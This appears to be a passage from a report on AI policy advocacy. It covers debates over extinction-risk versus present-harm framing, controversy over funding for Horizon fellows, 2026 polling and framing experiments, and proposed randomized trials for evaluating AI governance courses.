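Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, want lawmakers to deal first with the harms AI already causes. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Raji lists bias, misinformation, weakened copyright and the loss of privacy. These harms have identifiable victims, often in groups with little influence in Washington, and legislators can check later whether a remedy worked.

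Venkatasubramanian's main argument is that Congress pays attention to technology so briefly that advocates may get only "one shot" at a law. A spokesman for the think tank RAND replied to the charge of distraction that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. That is true of analysts, but a committee that uses its one markup of the year on licences for frontier models can't use it on discrimination in hiring.

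Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes a more moderate view, recommending that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent risks but still learn about the existential one. That judgement dates from 2025, and after the incidents of 2026 it is less obvious which risks are more urgent.

The conflict is also smaller for some policies than for others. With enough staff, a government office that can test models could check for both bias and hacking ability, but a moratorium on frontier training would not help someone whom an existing system has wrongly refused a loan.

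### Rejecting the catastrophe frame

At the Senate forum where Bourgon predicted extinction, Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, rejected fears of "god-like AI". Such critics put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Venkatasubramanian, who calls the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction", asks what the claims are based on and how likely they are to come true. These are fair questions, since a restriction has drawbacks from its first day, while nobody can measure the probability it is meant to reduce. "AI as Normal Technology" takes a similar but milder position.

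Others suspect that the existential-risk framing is a pretext. Soares quotes Republican Senator Ted Cruz, who thought regulation would put the United States behind China, and fellow Republican J.D. Vance, who thought it would "entrench the tech incumbents". Raji, whose politics are very different, also warned that licensing would favour OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, answered that rules aimed at frontier models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones.

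Later events complicate the theory that big companies want strict rules to keep out competitors. According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a backer of Leading the Future, a network of political committees at the centre of a campaign against AI laws. Yet in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for slower development. Since the industry has no single position, a student should ask who would gain from a particular clause.

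### The dispute over Horizon's funding

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. It gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has close ties to effective altruism. The three senators working most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

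Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Stretton thought fellows should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

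Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy denied playing an active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and said its payment to OpenAI was a grant for safety work and gave it no shares. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Zwetsloot did not tell Politico what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

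Politico also found a document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The document would have made a person who worried about catastrophe feel more welcome than one who thought the subject was nonsense, though it did not amount to a test of belief.

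Other outlets simplified the story as they retold it. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. The Daily Caller News Foundation presented the affair as the work of a left-wing billionaire's network. In Politico's follow-up, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen sceptical researchers complained that the funded staff were skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety.

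Zwetsloot gave a fuller defence to The Chronicle of Philanthropy the following month. He said that Horizon had a policy of refusing money from donors who wanted to use the fellowship to influence specific policies, and that it had other donors. He also said that one of its fellows was working on audits of AI tools for equity, which is not an existential-risk topic.

Later criticism came from the right and focused on chips. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Moskovitz's Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, and that two fellows had worked on export controls, which many effective altruists favour. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill on chip sales, but the newspaper did not establish whether the fellow was involved. The newspaper counted nine placements in Republican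 congressional offices and six in Democratic offices. An unnamed source said fellows held a wide range of views, and some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments. Horizon repeated that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions" and that host offices decide what fellows do.

Stretton's objection about money is the weakest part of the case against Horizon, because a senator's memo could affect Moskovitz's fortune only indirectly and Moskovitz has promised to give the proceeds away. Stretton's rule would also be hard to apply consistently, since almost anyone willing to pay for AI fellows has some opinion about AI.

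The objection about beliefs is more serious, and Horizon's reply only partly meets it. Even without policy positions or instructions from a donor, a programme can influence its fellows through the people it attracts, the speakers it invites and the risks it covers. But Horizon's critics haven't shown that Horizon influenced its fellows this way. Better evidence would be a list of speakers and readings for each year's training, and an anonymous survey of fellows' views before and after it. Skaggs's demand is the easiest to meet, since fellows can tell colleagues which donor pays their salary and what that donor is known to want.

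### The attacks of September 2026

Three years later, the federal government joined the attack. In mid-September 2026, the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, the department's head, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, one of its senior officials, called the ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Trump called fears about AI a "hoax".

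Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, gives several reasons for the campaign. The administration feared that regulation would help China and that a slowdown would hurt a stock market that AI companies had pushed up. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just issued loud warnings of their own. Attacking effective altruists was also a way to discredit worries about AI without answering them, and the movement was an easy target. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70% of respondents leaned left, about three-quarters were white, and the average age was 32.

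Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a Bull Moose Project report claiming that a network around Moskovitz had spent $5.9 billion. In the same coverage, Nathan Leamer of Build American AI accused a "huge ecosystem" of pushing "AI doomerism" with no regard for the consequences.

A fellow in Washington who uses a phrase such as "existential risk" may now sound partisan. The policies associated with the phrase carry less of that stigma. In October the White House put Michael in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents. Even an official who despises effective altruism may want to know when an AI system breaks into a government website.

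The public was much less dismissive than the president. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI eventually destroying humanity. Of all respondents, 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Among people who had voted for Trump, 60% saw at least a moderate risk. About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

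Other polls that year asked different questions:

| Poll | When | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | May–June | 27% think human extinction from AI is likely; 6% put AI among their top two issues |
| Politico, 2,064 adults | 13–15 September | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
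| AP-NORC | Published October | 64% think AI is developing too fast |

The wording explains much of the gap between 27% and 63%. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in ten might well call it a moderate risk, but wouldn't call it likely.

Forlini suggests that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the administration's campaign began. The Politico poll can't show this change because it surveyed people only once, between 13 and 15 September, just as the attacks were starting.

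A legislator will also want to know whether voters care enough about the issue to vote on it. In one poll, a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). These voters made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. The poll came before the Hugging Face attack became public, so the proportion may have changed. By October, data centres had become prominent in several big election races (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

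The same surveys offer some support for other ways of making the case. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Ortutay and Sanders found that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers. Voters evidently don't feel they have to choose between these two goals.

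### Experiments on framing

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 Britons. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated AI's possible effects.

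The headlines about existential risk somewhat strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This suggested that the headlines had distracted them, but the result fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third study, in which more participants each answered questions about every kind of risk. Participants in every group of that study also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

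This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which a person who reads about extinction stops caring about bias. It has little bearing on Venkatasubramanian's version, because participants could rate every risk as serious without having to choose between them, whereas a committee chair who schedules one hearing gives up another. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes herself concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also treats the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention as an open question.

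In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. The researchers calculated each message's strength from these choices.

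Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Although people in the researchers' focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, they seldom saw them as a political matter and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

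The method ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked theme can still motivate many people. It also records what people say would make them act, and nobody in the study had to write to a representative. The study tested only three messages about extinction, a small sample of the possible ones. One odd message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the mental health score, which suggests that a badly written sentence can drag down a whole theme's score. Trippenbach and colleagues also had a view before the test, since several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI or study its effects.

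The two experiments are fairly consistent. People who hear about extinction believe in it a little more and keep their other worries, but they would rather sign a petition about jobs. Jain's voters were similar in that they thought extinction likely but ranked other issues higher.

Neither experiment included officials as a group, and there is good reason to expect officials to react differently. A legislator hears about the same subject many times, from people whose interests are known, and has staff who can check a claim. A legislator could also lose an election by signing something foolish, while a survey respondent risks nothing by clicking on the wrong message. Officials also have to decide what to do next. One British parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Headline experiments don't measure whether a frame helps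 anyone answer that question.

ControlAI's briefings reached officials, but there was no comparison group that received a different framing. A campaign group could run such a comparison cheaply. It could send the same meeting request to 400 legislative offices, opening with a paragraph about extinction for a random half and one about recent security incidents for the other. It could then count how many offices in each half agreed to meet and how many later took a public position. Both paragraphs would have to be true and reflect the group's actual views. One trial in one parliament wouldn't settle the question for Washington, but it would be better evidence than anecdotes from either side.

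### When adapting becomes concealment

Everyone who writes for officials leaves things out, and the invented email in the previous section, which asked for 20 minutes to discuss reporting deadlines, left out human extinction. The omission was honest, because the case for a 72-hour deadline is the same whether or not the writer expects AI to kill anyone.

It would be different if the fellow wanted the deadline mainly to prepare for a moratorium. The official would then be helping with a project that nobody had described to them and that they might have refused to support. The fellow doesn't need to share every belief about AI, but should disclose those that would change the official's decision, and should never lie in answer to a direct question. García Martínez warns that an adviser who has to change the message to please one political party will lose that party's trust once people compare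 what they were told.

In April 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a proposal for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. According to Politico, he asked recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal wasn't final. Drafts often circulate privately, so seminar participants could debate whether this was ordinary caution or whether a proposal shared with so many staff was already public business.

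Trippenbach and colleagues recommend a subtler strategy, in which campaigners mobilise people over jobs and children. They expect this to create political demand for "structural measures" against AI risks more generally, and they published the strategy openly. But a truck driver who signs a petition about jobs and gets a law on testing frontier models may feel cheated, unless the campaign also fought for something that helps truck drivers. ControlAI speaks plainly, but it also moves in stages. Its statement asks for binding regulation, and its advisers focused on prohibition only after lawmakers understood the problem better. The group states its aim on its website, which is a reasonable defence, though a busy peer may not have read it.

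A seminar could practise this with a single policy. Each participant writes an opening sentence for a law on incident reporting in each of the four styles, and the group then asks what a sensible official would say next. These are constructed examples:

| Approach | Opening sentence | A fair reply |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction stated plainly | "Leading AI scientists warn of human extinction, and you should hear about early signs." | "If you believe that, why ask only for reports?" |
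| Security and incidents | "OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for four weeks before it told the government." | "Would this law have prevented the breach?" |
| Present harms first | "Patients have a right to know when an AI system has exposed their records." | "Does the law cover a system that wrongly denies them treatment?" |
| Catastrophe rejected | "You can require reports without believing that AI will ever escape human control." | "What would it cost a small company?" |

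The same person could honestly use any of these sentences, including the last, which is true whatever the speaker believes. But the last sentence becomes misleading if a speaker who expects extinction uses it to suggest that they don't. To find such cases, participants can read all four versions aloud to the whole group, with one member playing a reporter who has obtained every copy. Hearing the versions together will expose contradictions, but versions that differ only in emphasis will still seem consistent.

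Fellows should also rehearse an answer to whether AI could kill everyone, since an aide may ask at any time. They might say, "I think there's a real chance, but many experts disagree with me. I'd support this bill even if I were sure they were right, because you need to know when a company's system breaks into a hospital's network." Fellows who think the danger is negligible should say so just as briefly. Those whose salaries come from a donor with strong views on the subject should mention that in the same conversation.

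## Whether the teaching works

A programme could test whether its participants have learned to write better memos by comparing one that each wrote before the course with one written afterwards. Most of the figures programmes publish instead cover things that are easier to count, such as attendance, finished projects, satisfaction and jobs.

### What programmes count

BlueDot's most detailed figures are old and come from a course on technical alignment, not governance. They are still useful because *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) explains what BlueDot measured and why.

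| Measure | March 2024 course | June 2024 course |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who attended session 8 | 71% | 67% |
| Participants who submitted a project | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted projects that judges rated high-quality | 42% | 56% |
| Participants who submitted a high-quality project | 15% | 28% |

Jones thinks attendance may have slipped because BlueDot had added a week to the course. More people finished projects, possibly because BlueDot kept them in the same group throughout and gave them templates for the proposal and the write-up. But a template can improve a project without teaching its author much, and nobody knows what the same people could have written before the course. BlueDot had also relied on its own staff, facilitators and contacts as judges, but in June it advertised for judges and gave them a trial task, so some of the rise from 42% to 56% may come from a different standard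 of marking.

BlueDot would rather measure how much good its graduates do, but Jones points out that this takes years to show and is hard to attribute to one course. To assess skills, staff relied on interviews, facilitators' impressions and participants' projects. Jones judged that BlueDot did an "okay, but not excellent" job of teaching critical thinking, writing and the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones. Participants did best at acquiring knowledge, and most of those interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques. If governance courses follow the same pattern, their graduates will be able to explain what a compute threshold is but may struggle to advise a minister on where to set one.

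Recent figures for governance courses are scarcer. BlueDot Impact's advertising for its current governance course gives the hours, the format and the names of 25 organisations where its alumni work, but no figures for attendance, completion or learning. The list doesn't show how many alumni work at each organisation or whether they worked there before taking a course.

Horizon Institute for Public Service reports that nearly 90% of attendees at its three-day 2025 workshop in Washington, which had 42 participants, were more excited about a policy career afterwards. Horizon published the figure in an advertisement for the next workshop and did not say how many people answered. The figure is also a poor measure of one of the workshop's aims, which is to help people decide whether to work in policy at all. An attendee who decides, with good reason, against a policy career lowers the figure even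 though the workshop has helped them choose.

Students can even be less satisfied with teaching that helps them learn more. In a Harvard physics course, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) gave some students a polished lecture and others an active class on the same material. The students in the active class scored higher on a test but felt that they had learned less. Similarly, a seminar with a hard exercise may teach more than an evening with a charming guest speaker but get worse ratings.

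BlueDot Impact found that its alignment and governance courses shared almost two-thirds of their content when each lasted 13 weeks. Both began with four weeks of introduction and ended with a five-week project, and only the four weeks in between differed much. BlueDot acknowledges that the exact overlap is debatable, since someone could do a different project each time. Some people who took both courses complained that the repetition was dull, and others hesitated to apply for the second.

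The overlap also makes learning harder to measure. Someone who had already taken the alignment course would do well on a final test of the governance course partly because of what they had learned earlier. Without a test at the start, BlueDot would credit the governance course with what they learned in both.

### Why a good job proves little about a course

BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. It doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted or how it counted them. Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026) gives a 100% placement rate for its fellows. It also describes the core goal of the fellowship and the Career Accelerator as getting as many people as possible into technology policy work.

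Job placement figures are an unreliable measure of teaching because programmes choose people who were likely to succeed anyway. Suppose a course accepts 50 of 500 applicants. Without the course, 20 of those 50 would have found a policy job within a year, compared with 45 of the 450 it rejects. Even if the course teaches nothing, 40% of its graduates will get policy jobs, compared with 10% of the rejected applicants.

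Programmes also help people find jobs in ways that have little to do with teaching. BlueDot offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field. Participants in Horizon's accelerator can get up to $100,000, and Horizon's fellows get help finding a host office. These may be excellent ways to fill jobs, but they mean that a fellow's placement can't show whether the training taught them anything. A count of career changes would also miss people who improve in the jobs they already have, such as a congressional aide who does much better work after taking GovAI's evening programme.

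It would be fairer to compare applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed. Two people whose application scores differ by a point are probably about equally able, so a large difference in their later careers would be harder to attribute to selection. Programmes that already score applications would only need to add data on both groups' careers. But the comparison still couldn't separate the effect of the teaching from the effects of the contacts, the money and having the fellowship on a CV.

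Horizon's staff also survey hiring managers, who could give more direct evidence of whether the teaching works, such as how often they had to rewrite a fellow's memos. But the managers never saw the memos the fellow wrote before the training, so they can't tell whether the fellow's writing improved.

### Trials with officials and judges

Better evidence comes from Pakistan, where researchers have assigned officials to training at random. Those who get the training and those who don't should then be alike on average, so selection can't explain a difference between them.

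*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment with about 200 officials entering Pakistan's elite civil service. A lottery gave some of them a textbook on how to tell cause from correlation and the others a self-help book. Both groups wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising their book and one applying it to their work. Four months later, they watched and discussed a lecture by one of the book's authors.

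The academy that trains these officials held its usual exams four to six months after the workshop. Officials who had studied the textbook scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in research methods and public policy. The smaller gain would lift an average official above about 69% of the untrained group. Scores for teamwork, which the book doesn't teach, did not change. The researchers hadn't asked for the exams, so the officials had no reason to write answers to please them.

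The officials in the trial also had to choose between a programme to treat schoolchildren for worms and one to build school computer labs. They then read a summary of a randomised study which found that deworming had raised earnings up to 20 years later. Among those who had studied causal inference, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The other officials did not shift in this way. This result is closer than an exam score to what a fellowship aims for, because the officials used new evidence to change a recommendation.

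How far this applies to AI governance depends on the programme. The workshop in Pakistan was mandatory and counted for 5% of the officials' graduation requirements, and their results could affect their postings. The best essays also won vouchers worth up to $150. A student group that sets no homework can't expect the same effort. The comparison also favoured the textbook, since people who have studied statistics ought to know more about it than people who have read about personal growth. The comparison can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the reading and the essays.

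Another reason for caution is that the trial's public registration, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022), dates from December 2022, more than a year after the first results appeared. Researchers often register their planned outcomes before a trial so that they can't later pick the ones that came out well. The registration also describes a second experiment, with 300 tax officers, whose outcomes include how many reminder letters the officers send and how much tax they collect.

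*AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports a later trial, closer in subject, that randomly assigned senior Pakistani officials to workshops on AI. The workshops made officials more willing to adopt AI and affected how much money they allocated to digitisation. The trial also randomly exposed some officials to activism about AI fairness, which reduced both their willingness and the funding. Citizens rated the efforts of officials with AI training more highly, especially in land disputes, but the fairness activism lowered those ratings.

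Short training can evidently change what officials do, but each kind of training moved them towards its own message. This is a problem for judging a fellowship by whether its participants changed their minds. A student who finishes a course wanting stricter rules for AI companies may have learned to weigh evidence or may have adopted the opinions of the people who chose the readings. One way to tell the two apart is to test whether participants notice the flaws in a badly drafted proposal that the course's designers would like.

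The largest of these trials, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One got an AI assistant for legal work and training in how to use it, another got the same assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. Judges trained to use the assistant used it four times as much as those given the assistant and the general course. They also used it more for tasks such as improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to catch.

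Districts with more of the specifically trained judges also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly. The researchers had registered their analysis in advance. The result supports courses that have people practise the task they will do, such as writing a memo or reading a system card, over courses that explain the subject in general. But using an AI assistant is a much narrower skill than advising a government, and some of the increase came from the assistant itself, which a fellowship wouldn't supply.

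### What research on active learning adds

The seminars rest on a different body of research. Scott Freeman and colleagues (2014) combined 225 studies of university courses in science, engineering and mathematics. Students in active-learning classes scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on exams and similar tests than students in traditional lectures, who were about 1.5 times as likely to fail.

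This supports BlueDot's choice of discussion over lectures, though the students were undergraduates answering questions that mostly had right answers. A group can discuss a policy question confidently for an hour without anyone noticing a factual mistake. Organisers who can't get lecturers also need a different comparison, between running discussions and just sending people the reading list. A trial could test whether two hours with a facilitator add enough to justify the trouble of finding one.

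### A test that a course could run

A large open course could measure how well its teaching works without turning anyone away. BlueDot Impact reports on its *About us* page that it has trained more than 10,000 people and has run monthly courses since 2025, so it has plenty of participants. It could accept people as usual, then assign them by lottery to start now or in a later round.

BlueDot has found that a long wait puts people off, but the six-day version of its governance course would keep the wait to about two weeks. The trial could run like this:

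1. Everyone writes a half-page memo on an unfamiliar case in a supervised hour, without AI tools.
2. The lottery picks half of them to take the course, while the others wait.
3. Everyone writes a second memo on a different case. Half the people in each group get the two cases in the opposite order, in case one is easier.
4. Two former officials mark each memo without knowing who wrote it, whether the writer had taken the course, or which memo came first.
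5. The people who waited take the course.

The markers would score each memo on what a minister needs: a clear recommendation, a correct account of who has the power to act, evidence that supports the claim, and an answer to the most likely objection. BlueDot should publish the scoring guide and the planned analysis before the first memo arrives. It should also ask people who drop out to write the second memo, and perhaps pay them to do so. Otherwise the weakest participants may be missing from the trained group's results, which would make the course look better than it is.

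The number of people needed depends on how large an effect the course has. A common approximation is:

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5% when the course has no effect, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d.

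An effect of 0.5, about what Freeman and colleagues found for active learning, would need 15.7 / 0.25, or about 63 people per group. Smaller effects need far more people:

| Effect, in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.67 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 175 |

Sixty-three people would fill about eight of BlueDot's discussion groups. If only two-thirds of them wrote the second memo, BlueDot would need to start with about 94 people in each of the two groups being compared. People who share a facilitator also tend to do well or badly together, which raises the number needed somewhat, but adjusting for how well each person wrote in the first memo lowers it. Marking would take a manageable 84 hours if 126 people wrote two memos each and two markers each spent ten minutes on every memo.

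Smaller programmes could not do this alone. Horizon is training 35 fellows in 2026. Even if it found 35 equally strong people to wait as a comparison group, it could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.67 or larger, and it would miss a true effect of 0.5 nearly half the time. If it split the 35 fellows into two groups instead, it could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.95 or larger. Horizon's fellows also can't easily wait, because they have to be ready to look for a host office in the spring. Several student groups that use the same syllabus could pool their participants if they all set the same two cases and shared the markers.

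A trial with a waiting list can't show whether people still write better memos six months later if the second group has taken the course by then, because no untrained group is left for comparison. The Pakistani econometrics trial could measure effects that late because its other group never got the textbook training. BlueDot could copy that design by giving the second group a different course first, such as its biosecurity course, and the governance course half a year later. Both groups would learn something in the meantime. Those who took the biosecurity course would also have practised reading and arguing in a small group, so a difference between the two groups' memos would more clearly reflect the governance teaching itself.
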